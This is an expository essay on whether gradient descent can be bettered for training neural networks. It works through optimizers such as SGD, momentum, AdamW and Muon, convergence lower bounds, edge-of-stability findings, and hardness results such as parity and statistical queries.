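# Can gradient descent be improved on as a way to train neural networks?

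## How training fits a function, and what improving it could mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs fit a set of data. Nearly all networks are trained with some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest. It uses only local information, the slope of the misfit at the current weights. Whether another method could do better, and what "better" would mean, depends on some details of how the fitting works.

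A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of all the weights. In an image classifier, x holds pixel values and the output is a score for each category. In a language model, x is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network computes its output through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, often max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the nonlinearity is essential because two layers without it, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, multiply out to a single layer of the same kind, as does any number of them. The arrangement of layers is called the architecture, and once it is chosen, the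 weights completely determine the function.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. For numerical targets, a common choice is half the squared error, ½(f(x; w) − y)², averaged over the training examples. Language models use the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. With the data held constant, the loss is a function L(w) of the weights alone, and training adjusts the weights to make it small.

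The gradient, ∇L(w), lists how fast the loss changes as each weight moves on its own. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent subtracts it:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

### A fit with two weights

A minimal example is a linear model with two weights, f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training point, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. The loss is half the squared error. At w = (0, 0), the model outputs 0, so the error (output minus target) is −5 and the loss is 12.5. The gradient is the error times the input, −5 × (1, 2) = (−5, −10). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.5 to w₁ and 1 to w₂.

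| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 4.375 | 0.195 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Each step halves the error and so quarters the loss. More generally, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, where η is the learning rate and 5 = 1² + 2² is the curvature of the loss along the path. At η = 0.2 the factor is zero, and a single step reaches (1, 2). At η = 0.4 the factor is −1, and the weights jump between (0, 0) and (2, 4) forever. At any larger η, the weights diverge. The loss of a real network has different curvature in different directions, so a learning rate that suits one direction is too large or too small for another. Much of the work on better optimizers is an attempt to deal with this.

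In the example, getting the gradient took two multiplications. For a deep network, the corresponding procedure is backpropagation. A forward pass computes the output and stores every intermediate result. A backward pass then starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. At each layer, it uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output to compute the derivatives with respect to the layer's weights and its input, then passes the input derivatives to the layer below. Nudging each weight separately and measuring the change in the loss would take one evaluation of the network per weight, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives at once, and any rival to gradient descent has to compete with that efficiency.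 *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) puts the computation required at the same order as evaluating the function itself.

### From gradient descent to AdamW

Nobody trains a large network with the plain rule above. An exact gradient requires a pass over the whole training set, which for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would mean processing 33 trillion tokens to take one step. The first change is to use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch, takes a step, and draws another batch. That model's batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, which still allowed at least about 350,000 steps on the data that exact gradient descent would have used for one.

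Batch gradients are noisy, and momentum smooths them. Writing g for the current batch's gradient, the optimizer keeps a running vector m and updates

m ← βm + ηg, then w ← w − m

with β often around 0.9. Where successive gradients agree, the steps build up, to as much as 1/(1 − β), or ten times the plain step. Where they keep flipping sign, they mostly cancel.

The learning rate usually changes during training according to a schedule. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, it rose linearly to 0.0002 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of training, and near the end fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, describes the same warmup-stable-decay pattern. The late drop lets the weights settle, because batch noise moves them by an amount that scales with the learning rate. Averaging checkpoints (saved copies of the weights)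 can have a similar effect. In the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models, five of the six pre-training runs held the learning rate constant to the end, and the team then averaged the final checkpoints.

AdamW, for years the default optimizer, adds a separate step size for each weight. It builds on Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced, and it tracks two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

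m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

All operations act on each weight separately. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. They are corrected by using m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the step number. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. DeepSeek-V4 was trained with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻²⁰.

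The division by √v̂ is the important part because it makes the step independent of the loss's scale. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 100, so the step stays the same. A weight usually doesn't move by much more than η in one step, however large its gradient. In the two-weight example, with η = 0.1 and no decay, Adam's first step goes to (0.1, 0.1) even though the gradient for w₂ is twice that for w₁, because the division removes the difference.

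The last term, ηλw, is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero. Under plain SGD, adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss has the same effect. Under Adam it does not, because the penalty's gradient is also divided by √v̂, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, moved the decay outside the division, the change the W in AdamW refers to, and reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image classification. Their original formula did not multiply λ by the base learning rate. The version above does, as do the software library PyTorch and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), so changing the learning rate also changes the strength of the decay. With the peak learning rate of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model and λ = 0.1, the decay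 removes 0.002% of each weight per step.

AdamW has lately become less widely used in training large language models. DeepSeek-V4 used Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole, for most of its weights, and kept AdamW for the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaced AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer as well. But Muon and nearly all of AdamW's other competitors still start from a gradient computed by backpropagation on a random batch.

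### What the training loss leaves open

Training in the example starts at zero and ends at w = (1, 2), because every step is along the direction of the one input. But every other point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 also has zero loss. For example, w = (5, 0) gives 5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. All these weights give the same output on the training input, but on the input (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) give 1 and the weights (5, 0) give 5.

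The loss doesn't determine which answer is right, because it contains no term for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent happened to find the right function if the data come from the rule y = x₁ + 2x₂, but if they come from y = 5x₁, it found a wrong one that still fits the training data perfectly. A large network can have far more of this freedom, with enough weights to fit its training set in many different ways.

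Low training loss is rarely the end goal. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls the goals of optimization and deep learning "fundamentally different", since optimization aims to minimise an objective, while deep learning aims to find a suitable model from a finite amount of data. In Zhao's terms, training lowers the empirical risk, the average loss over the training examples, while the aim is a low population risk, the average loss over fresh draws from the same source. The population risk can't be computed directly, so training uses the empirical risk instead, and practitioners check the result on held-out examples that were not used in the updates. The gap between the two risks depends on how training uses the data. In a single pass over a very large corpus without duplicates, every batch is new to the network, so the loss on it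 before the update is close to the loss on held-out data. When training goes over a small dataset many times, the training loss can fall far below the population risk.

The loss is often also a stand-in for the measure we care about. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. In one AlgoPerf image-classification task, the network trains on a smooth loss over probabilities, but the target is a 22.6% error rate on validation images. Gradient descent can't use the error rate directly because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the number of mistakes.

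### Speed, reach and choice

"Can gradient descent be improved on?" is then at least three questions, and a method could do well on one without helping with the others.

An improvement in speed means reaching the same loss with fewer steps, fewer tokens, less computation or less wall-clock time. A claimed speed-up needs to name the resource, because an optimizer can take better steps that each take longer. Kasimbeg and colleagues found this for one implementation of Muon, which scored slightly better when they counted steps than when they counted seconds. The method that a new optimizer is compared with also needs to be tuned. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes nine steps to bring the error below 0.01. A new optimizer that fits the point in one step would look nine times faster, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 also takes only one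 step.

Reach concerns good solutions that the architecture can represent but training does not find. The two-weight example has no such problem, since any sufficiently small learning rate drives the loss to zero, but changing the model to f(x; w) = w₁w₂x, with the training point x = 1, y = 5, creates one. The weights (1, 5) fit perfectly, but the derivative for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so at (0, 0) the gradient is exactly zero and gradient descent never moves. Starting at (0.1, 0.1) avoids this trap, as do random starting values, but less obvious versions of it may remain in real networks. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the functions that an architecture can realise from the smaller set that a given training procedure can reach. It suggests, without proving it, that recurrent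 networks (which process a sequence one element at a time) can express some functions that gradient methods never reach, because the path to them crosses regions where the gradient nearly vanishes. An improvement in reach would be a method that gets the same architecture to a loss that gradient descent does not attain however long it runs. In practice every run has a limited budget, so it can be hard to tell whether gradient descent would never attain that loss or would only get there too slowly to be useful.

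Choice is about which of the many functions that fit the data training ends up with. These functions all have the same training loss, so it can't be used to compare them. An improvement would be lower error on new data at equal training loss, or another property people want, such as forgetting less of an earlier task while training on a later one. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the field has neglected this question. On their account, the success of large networks encouraged researchers to treat training as if it were convex optimization, where the loss has a single valley and methods differ only in how fast they reach the bottom. I think they are right that most optimizer papers report speed. But an improvement in choice is also harder to establish, because no preference among fitting functions is best for every source of data. For example, the weights (5, 0) do better than (1, 2) on some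 sources of data and worse on others.

Measurements can mix these questions. AlgoPerf times how long each method takes to reach a target on validation data, so a method can score well by lowering the training loss quickly, or by reaching functions that generalise better at the same training loss as its rivals. That is sensible for someone who just wants a good network soon, but one can't tell from the score alone which of the two effects produced it.

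### What counts as changing the optimizer

All three questions concern only the method that sets the weights, with the architecture, data and loss held constant. Many gains in deep learning come from changing those other things. In the K2-Horizon family, a difference in architecture lets one model nearly match another trained on the same data while using one-seventh as many weights per token. Better text or a different training objective can also produce a better network without a change to the update rule. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore fix the dataset, model and loss for each task. They contrast this with a popular speed contest on a small language model, where entrants may change the optimizer and the architecture together, so a record time does not show which of the two produced the speedup.

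The line between changing the optimizer and changing what it optimizes is not perfectly sharp. Weight decay under plain SGD is equally a change to the update rule and a change to the loss. Pascanu and colleagues describe a technique that replaces each weight in the network with a power of a new variable, which makes weights near zero hard to move and leaves many of them close to zero at the end of training. They point out that multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size, without changing the network, has the same effect on training. The technique can therefore be described as either a new architecture or a new optimizer. The distinction is clear enough for most of the evidence, and a claimed improvement to training must still outperform the rival method when both use the same network, data and loss.

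## Proved limits on how fast gradient methods converge

Theorems give the minimum number of gradients that any method needs for the hardest loss in a given class. For smooth convex losses, plain gradient descent needs many more gradients than this minimum, while momentum methods come close to it. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which plain gradient descent can be optimal, though for a much weaker goal.

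### The oracle model

A proof that no method can converge faster than a given rate must first specify what information a method can use. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin did this in the 1970s with the oracle model. The algorithm submits a point w, an oracle returns the loss and gradient there, and the algorithm uses all the answers so far to choose its next point. Speed is measured by the number of queries a method needs to reach a given accuracy on the worst loss in a stated class. The model allows unlimited computation between queries (Bubeck 2014, *Convex Optimization*). For a network, one query is one forward and backward pass, so the bounds count passes and ignore any other work a step requires.

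The standard class has three conditions. The loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Its curvature is at most some number M, so the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. The starting point is within a distance R of a minimum, which could otherwise be arbitrarily far away. Convexity matters because it means the gradient at one point gives a lower bound on the whole function, and every local minimum is a global one.

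For this class, gradient descent with step 1/M is guaranteed to bring the loss within 2MR²/(k + 4) of its minimum after k steps. *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work by Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), compares this guarantee with the lower bound. After k steps, any method that moves only along combinations of the gradients it has computed can still be 3MR²/(32(k + 1)²) above the minimum. Nesterov's 1983 method, now called accelerated gradient descent, guarantees 2MR²/(k + 1)². These bounds guarantee a loss within a millionth of MR² of the minimum after about 2 million steps of gradient descent or 1,414 steps of Nesterov's method. No method of this kind can guarantee that in fewer than 306 steps.

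The proof uses a loss whose variables form a chain. Up to scaling, it is

½[x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)² + … + (xₘ₋₁ − xₘ)² + xₘ²] − x₁

Each variable interacts only with its neighbours. If a method starts from zero, its first gradient is nonzero only for x₁. Once x₁ has moved, the next gradient also involves x₂, and each further query lets the method change one more variable. With three variables, the minimum is at (¾, ½, ¼), but after one query a method can have changed only x₁. With 2N + 1 variables, more than half are still zero after N queries, and their contribution to the loss gives the bound. For deterministic methods that aren't restricted to combinations of past gradients, the proof uses an adversary that chooses the function as the queries arrive, and the limit has the same order.

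### The condition number

The gap between gradient descent and the limit is easier to see when the curvature has a lower bound μ > 0 as well as the upper bound M. The ratio κ = M/μ is called the condition number. For a quadratic loss, M and μ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A loss with a large κ is shaped like a long, narrow valley.

The function ½(x² + 100y²), for example, has κ = 100 and its minimum at (0, 0). The gradient is (x, 100y), so a step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 100η. Above η = 0.02 the y-coordinate diverges, and below it x shrinks by less than 2% per step. The best fixed learning rate is 2/101, which shrinks both coordinates to 99/101 of their previous size at each step.

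| Method | Information used | Long-run error factor per step | Steps to cut the distance a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradient | 99/101 | About 690 |
| Momentum | Gradient | 9/11 | About 70 |
| Newton's method | Gradient and Hessian | 0 | 1 |

The momentum row uses Boris Polyak's 1964 heavy-ball method, the momentum update described earlier, with β = 81/121 and η = 4/121. The figure of 70 comes from the long-run factor, but an actual run from (1, 1) takes 93 steps because the error in y more than doubles on the first step before it starts to shrink.

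In general, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ for gradient descent and to √κ for momentum. At κ = 10,000, the same calculation gives about 69,000 steps for gradient descent and 690 for momentum. The lower bound for gradient-only methods on this class also grows as √κ, so they can improve on gradient descent by a factor that grows with κ, but on momentum only by a constant factor. Polyak's version of momentum has this guarantee only on quadratics, and on some other losses in the class it cycles forever. Nesterov's version evaluates the gradient at a point extrapolated along the current direction of travel, and it achieves the √κ rate across the whole class.

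The conjugate gradient method, which also uses only gradients, solves any two-variable quadratic in two steps, so the √κ limit doesn't apply to this function. The hard cases behind the limit need many more variables than steps, which large networks certainly have. A better rate also doesn't guarantee faster convergence on an easy problem. In a two-variable test with κ of about 33, Gasnikov and colleagues ran an accelerated method with a conservative step size. It first reached their target after 107 steps, compared with 149 for gradient descent, but it kept overshooting and didn't stay below the target until step 381.

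Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Here this divides the y-component by 100, so the step leads straight to the minimum. The bound doesn't apply to Newton's method, because it uses the Hessian as well as gradients. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the Hessian has about 2.6 × 10²⁴ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it, as Gauss–Newton methods do.

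Noise also reduces the benefit of momentum. When gradients come from random batches, standard accelerated methods accumulate the errors, while gradient descent does not. Gasnikov and colleagues show that large batches fix this and achieve the best possible total number of examples, which is the number of steps needed without noise plus the number of examples needed to average out the noise. The second number grows as 1/ε² for accuracy ε. When it dominates, acceleration cuts the number of sequential steps but hardly changes the total number of examples.

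### Non-convex losses

In the worst case, finding the minimum of a non-convex function takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) cite this result of Nemirovski and Yudin in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*. Theorists therefore study the easier goal of finding a point where the norm of the gradient is at most ε.

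Carmon and colleagues assume that the gradient changes at most M times as fast as the weights and that the starting loss is at most Δ above its lowest value. Gradient descent then needs at most 2MΔ/ε² steps to reach a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε. They proved that no algorithm can improve on the order ε⁻² under these assumptions, even if it is randomised and is given every higher derivative at each query. The functions they used in the proof are again chains, with more variables as ε shrinks.

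Under the stronger assumption that the Hessian also changes at a bounded rate, a form of Newton's method needs on the order of ε⁻³ᐟ² steps. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* that deterministic methods using only gradients can't match that, although the best of them do beat ε⁻².

Training uses noisy gradients. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, keeping the earlier assumptions and adding that the noise averages to zero and has bounded variance. The minimum number of gradient queries is then of order ε⁻⁴, which SGD attains. In their construction, each query reveals the next variable in the chain only with a small probability, of order ε², so noise multiplies the number of queries the search would otherwise need. For convex losses, noise only adds to that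 number.

Some methods converge faster by computing the gradient on the same random batch at two points and using the difference. They need a further assumption, called mean-squared smoothness, that when the weights move, the root-mean-square change in the single-batch gradient, taken over batches, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The optimal order under this assumption is ε⁻³.

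| Gradients | Further assumption | Order of queries needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | ε⁻² | Gradient descent |
| Exact | Hessian changes at a bounded rate | Between ε⁻¹²ᐟ⁷ and ε⁻⁷ᐟ⁴ (up to a logarithm) | Accelerated gradient methods |
| Noisy | Zero-mean noise, bounded variance | ε⁻⁴ | SGD |
| Noisy | The same, plus mean-squared smoothness | ε⁻³ | Variance-reduced methods |

A tenfold smaller gradient thus costs SGD 10,000 times as many queries in the worst case, against 1,000 times for the variance-reduced methods.

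None of these rates guarantees a good network, because a method can find flat points at the optimal rate and still stop where the loss is high. In the earlier example with f(x; w) = w₁w₂x, the gradient is zero at (0, 0), but the loss there is 12.5. This problem is separate from the existence of functions that gradient descent provably fails to learn.

### The edge of stability

The guarantees for gradient descent also assume that the learning rate η is small enough for the curvature. As the first worked example showed, gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature S is stable only while S is below 2/η. One would therefore expect the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, to stay below 2/η during successful training.

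In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness during full-batch training and found that it rose to 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining run. While it hovered there, the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. They saw this in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small transformer. Gradient descent with momentum showed the same pattern at a different threshold.

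Small enough learning rates avoid this regime, but they make training very slow. When the team followed the path of infinitesimally small steps for a VGG-type image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying stable throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329 steps. The classical guarantee may well hold for this network, but it applies to a version of gradient descent 50 times slower than the one people would use.

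The 2021 experiments left open why training doesn't diverge. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an answer that Damian and others had found in 2023. Suppose the weights are bouncing around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x away. The gradient they see is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

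where S is the sharpness. The middle term changes sign with x and averages out over the bounces. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative, so the bouncing also performs gradient descent on the sharpness. Larger bounces push harder towards flatter regions, until the sharpness falls below 2/η and the bounces die down.

The central flow is a smooth path that follows this averaged motion, descending the loss while applying just enough of the last term to hold the sharpness at 2/η. The team compared it with real training on six architectures, using part of a standard image dataset and a synthetic sorting task. It generally stayed close to the actual weights and predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations, while the path of infinitesimal steps drifted away. The match was worse at large learning rates and in networks with non-smooth parts such as max(0, t). The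 derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum.

They also analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When they removed the sharpness-reducing term from its central flow, the path entered sharper regions, the steps shrank and the loss fell more slowly. In these networks, the curvature along the path depends partly on the optimizer, whereas classical theory treats M and κ as fixed properties of the problem.

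Theorists have been relaxing the curvature assumption. One newer class of losses lets the curvature grow in proportion to the size of the gradient, as it does for eˣ. Its inventors proposed it to explain why clipping large gradients helps in training. *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) proves lower bounds for convex losses in this class, again using chains. But Gasnikov and colleagues caution that no theorem shows that whole deep networks belong to this class. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had also pointed out that an early guarantee for the class implied that the loss would fall steadily, which is not what they observed.

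### Where convex theory predicts real training

A different part of the theory has matched practice surprisingly well. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound for SGD on convex losses that assumes a limit on the average squared size of the gradients but not on curvature. The bound applies to the final weights and to any learning-rate schedule. For a constant learning rate over T steps, it is proportional to √((1 + H)/T), where H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/(T − 1) grows like the logarithm of T. Letting the learning rate fall linearly to zero over a fixed final share of the run removes the logarithm from the bound.

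Plotted over time, the bound looks much like the loss curves of language models, including the sudden drop when the learning rate starts to fall. It also reproduces two known patterns. The best peak learning rate is about twice as high for a cosine schedule as for warmup-stable-decay, and it shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps.

The team then used the bound to choose settings for language models with 124 and 210 million weights. They had tuned the learning rate for 50,000 steps, and calculated from the bound that they should multiply it by 0.525 for a run twice as long and by 0.375 for one four times as long. This lowered the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged, a gain that would otherwise have taken roughly 6% to 7% more training. In another test, they used the theory to predict correctly that the best learning rate would roughly double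 when the decay covered the whole run instead of the last fifth. The final loss fell from 2.9660 to 2.9535.

The gains are modest and the models are small, but the numbers came from the theory in advance. It is unclear why the theory works here, since the bound is for SGD on convex losses, while the language models have non-convex losses and were trained with AdamW. As Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge, the theory can't explain why one optimizer outperforms another, so its success with schedules is not evidence that the limits on gradient-only methods hold for neural networks.

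### What "optimal" means

*Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) gives the usual definition, under which a method is optimal for a class if its guarantee is within a constant multiple of the lower bound. The constant can be large. For smooth convex losses, Nesterov's guarantee on the remaining error is about 21 times the lower bound given above, though later work narrowed the gap by improving both the guarantee and the lower bound. Two optimizers could both be optimal in this sense even if one halved the cost of training a large model compared with the other, which would be a major advance.

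The definition also concerns a method's performance on the worst loss in the class. The ε⁻² limit for non-convex losses applies to both Newton's method and gradient descent, so neither has a better rate by that standard. Yet on the quadratic above, Newton's method needs one step and gradient descent needs about 690. The theorems give no evidence that real data and architectures produce losses like the chains in the proofs.

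Finally, the limits apply to methods that treat the loss as a black box. Bubeck calls this "extremely wasteful" when the formula for the loss is known. In convex optimization, interior-point methods use the structure of a problem, and where they applied, they generally outperformed black-box methods that were thought to be unimprovable. Anyone training a network knows its architecture, how its weights are grouped into matrices and how the loss depends on its outputs. The black-box bounds don't establish how much faster an optimizer could be if it used that knowledge.

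## Functions that gradient descent provably fails to learn

Gradient descent cannot learn some functions in any practical amount of time. Many of them cannot be learned by any other efficient algorithm either, so replacing gradient descent would not help. Functions that a different algorithm learns easily are stronger evidence that gradient descent can be improved on.

### Problems that are hard for every algorithm

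Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* studies a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and outputs + or −. The paper proves that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. If an algorithm could decide this in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size), then every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including the travelling salesman problem, could also be solved in polynomial time.

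The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Set splitting means dividing items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the list {1, 2}, {2, 3}, putting item 2 on its own works. Blum and Rivest give each item its own input bit. An example with only that bit on is labeled −. The all-zero input is labeled +, and so is an example for each listed subset with all its items' bits on. Suppose the network outputs + exactly when neither hidden unit rejects the input. Then at least one hidden unit must reject each item's example, and each item goes in the group of a unit that rejects it. If one unit rejected the examples for every item in a listed subset, it would also reject their sum, which is a + example. The network can therefore fit the data if and only if a valid split exists. Six more examples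 rule out other ways for the output unit to combine the hidden units.

*Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al.) shows that getting the total error below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that is probably harder than any in NP.

NP-completeness doesn't imply exponential running time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in less than exponential time. But such algorithms can be useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that a similar algorithm announced by OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

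The training theorems concern worst-case data and a network fixed in advance, and practitioners face neither condition. Blum and Rivest also considered a variant whose output unit computes exclusive-or, and training it is NP-complete too. But a single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any data this variant can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Using far more weights than the data require similarly avoids the difficulty.

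The cryptographic results apply whatever network is trained, because they allow the learner to output any program that predicts well. A small network can compute the decryption function of a public-key cipher. Anyone can generate training examples by encrypting known messages, so an algorithm that learned to predict the labels would break the cipher. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys the first results of this kind, by Kearns and Valiant. If factoring is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every constant-depth network of majority gates, which output the value that most of their inputs have.

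Later proofs needed fewer layers and simpler data. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen et al., 2022) covers networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) needs only one hidden layer, but adds a little Gaussian noise to the labels. The second paper's hard networks combine ReLUs, units of the form max(0, t), into a zigzag that repeats along one hidden direction. An algorithm that did even slightly better than always guessing the mean would yield a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

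Cryptographers believe that this lattice problem is hard, but such beliefs can be wrong. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that undermines the assumed hardness of two related problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Li and colleagues assume only that the problem is hard for lattices in general.

Even if the assumptions hold, the hard functions are essentially ciphers. Zhao points out that the theorems imply only that some assumption about the data is necessary, not that practical networks are unlearnable. Because these limits apply to every efficient algorithm, they give no reason to prefer another method to gradient descent.

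### Parity

Parity is different, because a simple algorithm solves it. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The task is to predict the labels of new inputs, which is easy once the subset is known.

Write sᵢ = 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and sᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. Every example is then a linear equation in the sᵢ, with arithmetic modulo 2. Three examples on three bits might be:

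| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

The first and third equations give s₃ = 1, the second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset is {1, 3}. Gaussian elimination finds the subset the same way for any n. With n + 10 random examples, the chance that more than one subset fits is below 1 in 1,000. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) states that solving m such equations takes on the order of mn² operations, which is 36,000 for 40 examples on 30 bits.

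Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on the same problem. Its one hidden layer had 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity on n bits. Training became harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits the network still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

The reason is that the average gradient is almost the same for every hidden subset. Let f be the network's output and h the target, with labels written as +1 and −1. For the squared loss, the average gradient is

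E[f∇f] − E[h∇f]

where E is the average over all inputs. The target appears only in the second term, which is the correlation between h and the derivatives of the network's output. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero, and the 2ⁿ parities behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of any fixed function with all of them add up to that function's mean square. A parity picked at random therefore accounts for only 1/2ⁿ of the total on average.

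Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the variance of the gradient across hidden subsets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is a bound on the mean squared size of the network's derivatives. At n = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no larger than about G/33,000. Averaging over m examples leaves noise of roughly G/√m, so detecting this signal takes about a billion examples, while Gaussian elimination can find the subset from 40. The bound holds for any weights and any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

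This argument works only if the subset is random, since someone who knew the subset could design a network around it. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that for any fixed parity above some minimal size, slightly perturbed gradient descent on an ordinary network with one hidden layer of ReLUs still learns nothing meaningful.

Gaussian elimination needs perfect labels, because combining equations compounds any errors in them. One could search for n correctly labeled examples, where n is the number of bits, but with n = 10,000 and 1% of labels wrong, the chance that n random examples are all correct is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports a wide consensus that parity with noise is hard for all efficient algorithms, even when the error rate is as low as 1/√n, which is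 1% here. So on parity, the best known method far outperforms gradient descent only when the labels are almost free of errors.

### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns's statistical query model generalizes the argument. In this model, an algorithm submits a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data instead of seeing individual examples. The average can be off by up to some tolerance τ, and the error can be whichever one within that limit most hinders the algorithm.

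Gradient descent with large batches fits the statistical query model, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples, known only to within some error τ. A network with p weights makes p queries per step. For parity, a query's answer depends on the hidden subset of bits only through a correlation. The squared correlations add up to at most 1 across all subsets, so at most 1/τ² subsets can change the answer by more than τ. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million subsets. There are about 10³⁰ subsets of 100 bits, so finding the hidden one takes around 10²⁴ queries.

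The limit also applies to many possible replacements for gradient descent, so switching to them would not make parity learnable. Momentum and Adam change only how an algorithm uses the answers to its queries, which the statistical query model does not restrict. The entries of a curvature matrix are averages over examples too, so a second-order method that estimates them from large batches is also a statistical query method.

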